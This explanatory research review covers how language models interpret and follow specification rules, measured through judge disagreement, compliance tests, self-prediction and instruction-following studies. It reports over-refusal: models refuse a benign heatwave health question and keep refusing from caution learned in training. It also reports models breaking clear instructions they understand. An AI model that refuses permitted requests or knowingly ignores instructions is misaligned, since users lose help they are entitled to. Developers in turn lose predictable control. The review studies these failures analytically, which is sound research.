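A broad reading forbids the first reply and permits the second, and a narrow reading does the opposite, so a broad reading is not the same as a strict one.

To find out how judges read rules by default, He and colleagues took the conversations in which the two instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model also gave without any instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, but the tendency varied by rule. Most leaned towards the narrow reading on a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, and on one about not offending non-Western cultural traditions. The broad reading dominated completely on rules about existential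 risk and about supporting life and liberty.

The medical advice rule was one of the five whose verdicts changed least when a single judge, Qwen2.5 32B, read the rules in different ways. Judging from the published entropy, the different readings changed the verdict in only about one conversation in twenty. This is probably because few conversations were about health, so the result doesn't show that the rule is clear in cases like the heatwave question. The equality rule had the most stable verdicts of all 56 rules on this test, but the five judges disagreed about it most. A single model can evidently give steady verdicts on a rule that other models read differently.

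He and colleagues gave all five judges the same instruction. The next table shows the result as the average entropy for each of the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

| Rule, shortened | No instruction | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
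| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

A shared instruction usually reduced disagreement, but most of it remained. The reductions may also slightly overstate the instruction's effect. He and colleagues chose the five rules that caused the most disagreement under the prompt without an instruction, so almost any other prompt might have lowered it somewhat. A control with an irrelevant instruction would have shown how much of the reduction came from the reading strategy.

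### Settling the cases in advance

Berlin and Swanda (2026) work at Cisco, which labels conversations by category of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they tried to leave the judge less to interpret by replacing paragraph-long definitions with documents that set out required elements, the order of decisions, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

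Six models labelled 1,200 WildChat conversations for each of three categories, once with the paragraph and once with the long document. They gave separate labels for whether anybody was trying to cause harm and whether harmful material appeared. Berlin and Swanda then compared the other five models' labels with those of Claude Opus 4.6, and weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are in practice.

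The largest improvement among the 30 comparisons was for GPT-5.4 Mini on intent to harass. It disagreed with Opus on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the long document, a 57-fold reduction. The median reduction was between five- and sixfold. The smallest was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hate speech content, from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

Part of the gain in agreement may come from labelling fewer conversations as harmful. The long documents exclude fiction without a real target, hostility towards the AI and several other things that had triggered the short definitions. If two conversations in 1,000 count as harassment, two models can disagree about half of them and still have a disagreement rate of only one per 1,000. The sample had as few as 16 conversations labelled as harassment under the long document.

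The results on HarmBench, a set of mostly harmful requests, don't have this problem. Three leading models with the long document disagreed about intent to commit non-violent crime in 84 of 1,000 cases. Three human annotators with the same document disagreed in 301. Berlin and Swanda found that people often put a case in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the exclusions. For harassment, the gap was small, with 38 disagreements among the models and 43 among the annotators.

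Most of the remaining disagreements checked by hand were real ambiguities. The models cited different provisions of the document, and the right choice depended on how suspicious to be of the user. A developer could write 300 lines on medical advice that settle the questions about the heatwave, the heart patient and the feverish toddler, but the judges might still disagree about a user who says she is a nurse.

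### From a specification to a test of conduct

Conduct is harder to measure, because someone has to turn the specification into requests. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, built a general procedure for this and applied it to 11 documents, including the Model Spec of 18 December 2025 and Claude's Constitution. It has five steps:

1. They extract candidate rules, each with the passage it comes from. The two specifications supplied 572.
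2. Three models decide whether an AI assistant could obey or break the rule in a single response. This removes duties that only a company could carry out, and 68% of the rules from the two specifications passed.
3. They drop rules that they could test only by asking for prohibited content.
4. For each remaining rule, they generate four requests: a direct one, one set in a scenario, a borderline case and one that applies pressure. Every model gets the same requests, and doesn't see the rule.
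5. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, sees the rule, the request and the reply. It calls the reply compliant (0), marginal (0.5), a violation (1) or not applicable.

The compliance score averages these values for each rule and then weights the rules:

$$\text{CAS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \bar{v}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\bar{v}_i$ is the average violation for rule $i$, excluding replies marked not applicable. The weight $w_i$ is 5 for a hard constraint, which uses a word such as "must", and 1.5 for a softer rule with "should". Suppose a specification has one hard rule against specific medical advice and one soft rule about plain language. A model complies with the medical rule on the direct request and in the scenario, is marginal on the borderline case and breaks the rule under pressure. Its average violation for that rule is 0.375. If it always writes plainly, the model's score is 1 − (5 × 0.375)/6.5,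 or 0.71.

Extraction can lose part of a rule. A human expert checked 56 extracted rules against their sources and found 53 faithful, but several of those 53 had lost a qualification. One prohibition lost its exemption for cases where compliance would enable a worse harm. A model that correctly applied the exemption would count as breaking the rule, so the procedure tends to overstate violations.

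### Whose hard constraints, and counted how

Rhodes and Singer report that GPT-4o fails 70.7% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification, while two Claude models fail 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's. A constraint counts as failed if the model broke it on any of the four requests, and the figures compare models on different documents. The table shows the comparisons separately.

| Violations of hard constraints | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 |
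|---|---|---|---|
| Rules broken at least once, own developer's document | 70.7% | – | 0.0%, 9.1% |
| Replies, own developer's document | 36.2% | – | 0.0%, 3.4% |
| Replies, Model Spec | 36.2% | – | 19.5%, 19.1% |
| Replies, Model Spec, direct and pressured requests only | 41.5% | 31.7% | 22.0%, 23.2% |

The third row is the fairest comparison of GPT-4o with the Claude models, because the document and the requests are the same. GPT-4o still does worse, but by a factor of about two. The Claude models have a near-perfect record on their own document partly because it is an easier test. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no connection with either company, also had an overall compliance score 12.3 points higher on the Constitution than on the Model Spec. After adjusting for the difficulty of the documents, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that any of the three models did better on its own developer's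 specification.

GPT-4o also predates this version of the Model Spec by 16 months, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that text. GPT-5.5 came out four months after the document. Based on the last row, which uses the two kinds of request that GPT-5.5 answered, the model seems to fall between GPT-4o and the Claude models. But that row has only about 80 replies per model, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models is seven or eight replies.

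The number of violations counted varied considerably with the judge. Rhodes and Singer gave the same 40 GPT-4o replies to three judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted 9 violations of hard constraints, Claude Opus 4.5 counted 14 and GPT-5.4 counted 17. The overall ranking of the models hardly changed, so a developer could use such a test to choose between models, but shouldn't quote 36% as the rate at which GPT-4o breaks the rules.

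### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

If several models trained on one specification behave differently in the same situation, the text may not specify what they should do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this idea on OpenAI's models. They generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats. They scored replies from 12 models from 0 to 6 for how strongly each reply favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

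Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then checked replies from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and the majority verdict counted. All five models broke the Model Spec on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues reason that if very different replies all break the specification, it probably leaves no acceptable option. They also read such cases and found principles that contradict each other or are open to several readings.

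The statistics support a weaker conclusion, because the models failed more often overall in the high-disagreement sample. At least one of the five models failed on 82.1% of those requests, compared with 23.9% in the random sample. Among requests that at least one model failed, all five failed on 6.2% in the high-disagreement sample and 4.6% in the random sample. Disagreement between models is thus a good way to find difficult requests, but a person still has to read the specification to find out whether its wording caused the difficulty.

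The judges also disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict about 70% of the time. In the group of requests with the most disagreement between models, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply.

### One model as actor and judge

Comparing how a model interprets a rule when judging and when acting requires the same model to do both. Most of these studies did not meet this condition. He and colleagues, like Berlin and Swanda, used judges to assess existing ChatGPT conversations, and Rhodes and Singer deliberately kept judges and tested models separate. In the stress tests, o3 was both a judge and one of the models judged, but the published results combine its verdicts with those of two other models.

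In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer's model should, at a minimum, judge its own replies to comply with the developer's specification. They wrote 20 test requests for each statement in OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules that Google researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. The models approved their own replies at rates of 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

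A rate below 1 shows that a model sometimes writes replies that it then judges to violate the statement. The model was given the statement only when judging replies. When writing them, it was given only the request, so the statement could affect its replies only through training. A rate below 1 therefore does not necessarily show that the model interpreted the statement in two different ways.

The two roles diverged on one Model Spec statement, which required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer, and not to detail what the advice was for. When the models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think that the judges applied the wording too literally. The models' conduct fits a broad reading of the statement and the verdicts fit a narrow one, even though the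 judges in the statutory construction study favoured broad readings by default. But the models may have explained CPR because they were trained to help in emergencies, without interpreting this statement at all.

A high rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model interprets "medical advice" as meaning only a diagnosis. If it answers parents' questions about how much ibuprofen to give and then judges its own answers, it would rate them as compliant, because a dose isn't a diagnosis. It would score 1.0 on a rule against medical advice that it regularly breaks by the developer's standard. Using the same model to answer and to judge hides the misreadings that the model makes consistently.

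A high score can also come from a lenient judge rather than a well-behaved model. In the experiment by Rhodes and Singer, switching judges raised the average compliance score by 0.04 or lowered it by 0.10. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in SpecEval is 0.057, so a difference in the judges' strictness could account for it. Ahmed and colleagues found similar scores when they averaged over three judges, which makes this less likely, but the two companies' models were still judged against different documents.

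Judges may also favour some models over others. Berlin and Swanda cite Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models tend to rate their own writing too highly. Rhodes and Singer checked for a related bias because their main judge was a Claude model assessing two other Claude models. Using judges from Google and OpenAI changed the Claude models' scores about as much as other models' scores, with a largest relative shift of 0.045. This suggests little favouritism towards models from the same company, but a model might still be biased when judging its own replies.

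A better test would give the model the rule both when it replies and when it judges replies. The heatwave example already covers the first part, since the rule was in the system prompt when the model refused 28 times in 100. A different judge could label those 100 replies as refusals or answers without deciding what "medical advice" means. In fresh conversations, the developer would show the same model the rule, the question and two replies, one refusal and one answer, and ask whether each complies. A verdict that only the refusal complies would not match the model's conduct. The developer would also have to include clear cases to check whether competing pressures caused the mismatch.

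## Which measure predicts whether an instruction is followed

A developer can't sample replies to every request before launch, so it would help to have a signal of how likely a reply is to follow the rule. Asking the model or reading its token probabilities could provide one. The most direct comparison of such signals used precise instructions, such as a ban on commas. It therefore tests how well each signal predicts whether a model will follow an instruction, but not how the model interprets a term like "medical advice".

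### Scoring a signal on six replies

Suppose a model writes six replies under instructions such as the ban on commas, and after each one gives its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it followed the instruction. A program then checks whether it did. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Stated confidence | Instruction followed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | 85 | No |
| 3 | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | 60 | Yes |
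| 5 | 50 | No |
| 6 | 40 | No |

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect response gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Three correct and three incorrect replies form nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect reply. Reply 1 has higher confidence than all three failures. Replies 3 and 4 each have higher confidence than replies 5 and 6 but lower confidence than reply 2. The signal ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing 0.5. Ties count as half, so a model that always states a confidence of 90 also scores 0.5.

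AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. The model's average confidence here is 67.5, though it followed just half of the instructions, and the AUROC would be the same if it had stated 30 points less each time. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes discrimination, the ability to rank, from calibration, how closely the stated confidence matches the real error rate. A developer needs discrimination to send the riskiest replies to a human, and also needs calibration to quote the confidence to a user as a probability.

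### The direct comparison

*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares several signals on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. It tests four small open models: two versions of Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini.

| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
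| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is that the reply follows the instruction | Written answer to a question |
| Probability of "true" | Ask whether the reply is correct and read the probability of "true" | Answer probability |
| Sequence probability | Multiply the probabilities of the reply's tokens | String probability |
| Entropy | Average how widely the model spreads its probability at each token | Derived from the same token probabilities |
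| Probe | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers | Neither asks nor uses output probabilities |

All of these signals apply to a reply that already exists, so they predict whether the checker will pass it.

Many of the results were close to chance. One problem was that replies that followed their instructions differed in length from those that didn't, and length alone changes a sequence's probability. Heo and colleagues therefore built controlled versions of the test, with replies from GPT-4 or from a pool of models. The signals performed worst when the errors were subtle. The probe did better but was still inadequate in the harder cases.

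The controlled versions make the comparison fairer but also change what it measures. When Mistral assigns a probability to a reply that GPT-4 wrote, it is scoring text that it wasn't about to write itself. Its stated confidence in that reply is closer to an assessment of another model's work than to a report on its own.

Violations are hard to detect from sequence probability because differences in wording unrelated to the instruction can have a much larger effect. As a rough illustration, suppose a 300-token reply breaks the ban on commas once, with a comma of probability 0.3 where an allowed token would have had 0.8. The comma lowers the reply's probability by a factor of less than three. But if the tokens in another reply of the same length have an average probability of 0.79 instead of 0.80, that reply is about 44 times less probable because its wording is slightly less predictable.

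The probe's lead is also of limited use to the developer. *Do LLMs Know Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, a companion study from Apple, found a direction in the models' internal activations that correlated with following instructions. The direction carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it was related more to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or instruction was. A probe trained on instructions about commas and word limits may therefore fail on instructions about medical advice. Training a probe on those requires examples labelled as compliant or not, and someone has to decide what "medical advice" covers before labelling them.

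### Newer models, on other tasks

A brief search found no repeat of the comparison on newer models. Work from 2026 measured the same signals on other tasks, where they performed considerably better.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.83 for Qwen3.5 397B, 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probability of "true" scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on the two models where it was available. A signal based on ten sampled answers scored between 0.87 and 0.92 and beat stated confidence on every model except Claude.

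The results for small open models are quite different. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), the probability of "true" scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on one set of factual questions, and the plain probability of the answer scored between 0.88 and 0.90. On a second set, the plain probability scored only between 0.73 and 0.78. The ranking of the signals evidently depends on the model and the task, so we can't apply any of these figures to a rule in a system prompt. Factual questions also suit plain probability, because the answer is often a name or a date and the model's uncertainty about it shows up in a few tokens.

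Stated confidence is available when the developer can't get token probabilities, and it seems to be the signal that could improve most with better models. There is still no evidence of this for instruction following.

### Training a model to forecast itself

The strongest case for asking a model directly comes from models trained to answer questions about themselves. *Looking Inward* put a prompt inside a hypothetical question, such as "Suppose you were asked the following", and asked the model to predict a property of its reply. The property might be the reply's second character, whether a number would be even, or whether the chosen option would favour wealth. The researchers then sent the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared the reply with the prediction. Models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

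Each model was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. A second model was trained on the same examples, so that it had the same information about the first. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on tasks not used in training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
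| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model did better on itself, so a difference in capability can't fully explain the result. GPT-4o didn't lack data either, since its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

The model's predictions also changed when its behaviour did. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where this training changed its behaviour, the model predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

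The model may work out the first word of its reply internally, then use that word to identify the property it was asked about. This would fit the failures, which mostly involved longer replies. Even after training, models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a main character or the length of a reply no better than if they had always guessed their most common behaviour.

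The task most like keeping a rule was predicting whether a model would abandon its answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Training produced useful predictions, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

Later work is divided on whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar when they compared models that were near-copies of each other. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Models trained on another model's data did as well as those trained on their own. Blandfort and Pawar showed models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them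 to forecast the rest. These forecasts correlated at 0.19 with the models' actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from the same records correlated at 0.28. They also found that training a model on its own record changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to have random preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. Untrained models' reports were unrelated to these preferences. General knowledge about people therefore can't easily explain accurate reports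 from the trained models, although training may have stored the preferences as facts that the models can look up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on such access mixed, which seems fair.

A model can learn to predict simple properties of its replies. Whether it refuses is probably one of the simpler ones, because the opening words usually determine it. Gondil's models predicted their refusals fairly well without being trained to do so when they saw the actual request. It is probably harder for a model to predict whether a long answer about sore knees will drift into medical advice in its fourth paragraph, as with the film review.

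### Clear instructions that models abandon

A measure that perfectly predicted compliance still wouldn't show how a model interprets a rule, because models break rules they understand. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, produced such failures deliberately. A user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU", and ask one more question. The model answers "USA" if it follows the instruction and "EU" if it follows the pattern.

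They ran this on 13 models with five fixed answers of that kind. Eight other instructions required longer replies, such as a Russian translation after turns with French translations. For the fixed answers only, the models also predicted, just before the last question, which they would do. The table gives averages over conversations with 1 to 50 inserted turns.

| Model | Followed, fixed answer | Followed, longer reply | Predicted it would follow, fixed answer | Predictions that were right |
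|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 14% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% | 22% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 5% | 98% |

Compliance with the fixed answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and an unusual concept of "USA" in Qwen would not plausibly explain that range. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the required answer was true or friendly, such as "The earth is round", and 6% of the time when it was false or unfriendly. The model surely understands "flat" as well as "round", so the difference points to competing aims.

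Reasoning raised Hermes-4 70B's score on the fixed answers from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2's from either 10% or 17% (Camassa and Shiller give both figures) to 64%. But Hermes sometimes reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote the pattern anyway, a clear case of a model interpreting an instruction correctly and not following it.

One could reply that these models are interpreting the conversation. The user has watched the assistant answer "EU" 50 times without complaint, so it is reasonable to think the instruction may have lapsed. But that concerns whether the instruction still applies, and its words mean the same thing either way.

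The models' self-predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average. Judging from the published compliance rates, always guessing each model's more common response would be right about 86% of the time. Models mostly predicted that they would follow the pattern, so the predictions were accurate for Gemini, which usually followed it, and inaccurate for Llama, which often did not. Asking for a prediction also changed some models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 23 percentage points more often after making a prediction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 27 points less often.

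Other work tries to sort failures by cause. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives a small model the same input under the usual instruction and under a clearly defined alternative. If the model gives the usual answer to the alternative instruction, it has ignored that instruction and defaulted to its usual behaviour. Kariyappa (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, separates failures to identify an instruction, to resolve a conflict between instructions, and to carry one out. Neither approach covers cases where the model identifies, accepts and carries out an instruction but interprets it in a way the developer didn't intend.

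### Replacing the term with the model's own definition

A fairly simple test could isolate that last kind of failure. No study appears to have run it, so all the numbers in the following illustration are invented.

1. In a fresh conversation, the developer asks the model what "medical advice" covers. It answers: "telling a particular person which diagnosis, treatment or dose applies to their case".
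2. The developer collects borderline requests, including the heatwave question, and a few clear ones, such as how much ibuprofen a three-year-old can have. For each request the developer records the stated interpretation, the answer probability, the string probabilities and the number of refusals in 100 replies.
3. The developer replaces "medical advice" in the system prompt with the model's definition, changes nothing else, and repeats the measurements.
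4. The developer repeats them once more with a definition that is deliberately too broad: "making any statement about how to look after one's health".

If step 3 produces no change, the model's definition may match how it already interprets the term, or the wording of the rule may not affect its behaviour. The broad definition is included to distinguish between these two explanations.

Suppose models A and B, described earlier, and a new model, C, all give the same narrow definition. A and B refuse the heatwave question equally often, but for different reasons. The table shows refusals in 100 replies.

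| | Heatwave: "medical advice" | Heatwave: own definition | Heatwave: broad definition | Ibuprofen: "medical advice" | Ibuprofen: own definition | Ibuprofen: broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 | 27 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Model B | 28 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Model C | 28 | 29 | 30 | 95 | 96 | 95 |

Model A's behaviour doesn't change when its own definition replaces the term, but it refuses the heatwave question nearly every time when given the broad definition. Since the wording affects its behaviour, its stated definition is probably close to the reading it acts on. That definition excludes the heatwave question, so the 27 remaining refusals must have another cause, most likely caution learned in training, and a better definition wouldn't remove them.

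Model B almost stops refusing the heatwave question when the rule uses the model's own definition. When the rule said "medical advice", the model was acting on a broader reading than the one it stated, so its verbal answer misrepresented its interpretation. Making the definition explicit was not enough to reduce refusals, since the equally explicit broad definition did not reduce them. The developer can fix the heatwave question by keeping the narrow wording. Model B's weak compliance on ibuprofen is a separate problem that no definition fixes.

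Model C behaves the same under all three rules. The next step would be to delete the rule. If the refusals stay at 28 and 95, they come from training rather than the rule, and the model's behaviour is not evidence of how it interprets the term.

In a fourth possible result, refusals of the ibuprofen question would fall from 95 to 40 under a model's own definition. The definition would then have left out something that the term covered, making the model's stated interpretation narrower than the one it used. For instance, the parent is asking about a child, but the model may take "their case" to mean the case of the person typing.

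The other measurements show which of them had been tracking the model's conduct. These are Model B's results for the heatwave question:

| Measurement | Rule says "medical advice" | Rule gives own definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stated interpretation | "No, this is general health information" | "No, this isn't about a particular case" |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the stock refusal and the stock helpful reply | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.03 |
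| Refusals in 100 replies | 28 | 4 |

The answers hardly change, because they already described the narrow definition. The string probabilities change with the refusals, as expected. With 20 borderline requests instead of one, the developer could calculate how well the probability of "Yes" tracks the refusal rate under each rule. A correlation of 0.2 under the term and 0.8 under the definition would mean that Model B's answers predict how it follows the definition much better than how it follows the rule as written.

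The nearest published experiment suggests that models can act on a substituted meaning, but that other text in the prompt might interfere with the test. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substituted word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence after the redefinition, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", could make "mouse" the more probable completion again, although such sentences had little effect when there was no redefinition. They tested one model, supplied the definitions themselves and measured next-word probabilities rather than behaviour. Still, a developer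 whose system prompt mentions medical topics elsewhere should check that those lines don't pull the definition back towards the ordinary meaning.

With 100 replies per rule, a change of ten percentage points in the refusal rate could easily be chance, because the difference between two batches with a true rate of 28% has a standard error of about six points. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 replies per prompt, which would raise the standard error to about 12 points. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by 15 or less. Model B's drop of 24 points would count as neither. They also discarded edits that changed several things at once. Replacing a term with its definition risks doing this because the definition is longer. Running the test with three rewordings of the model's definition would show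 how much the refusal rate varies with wording when the meaning stays the same.
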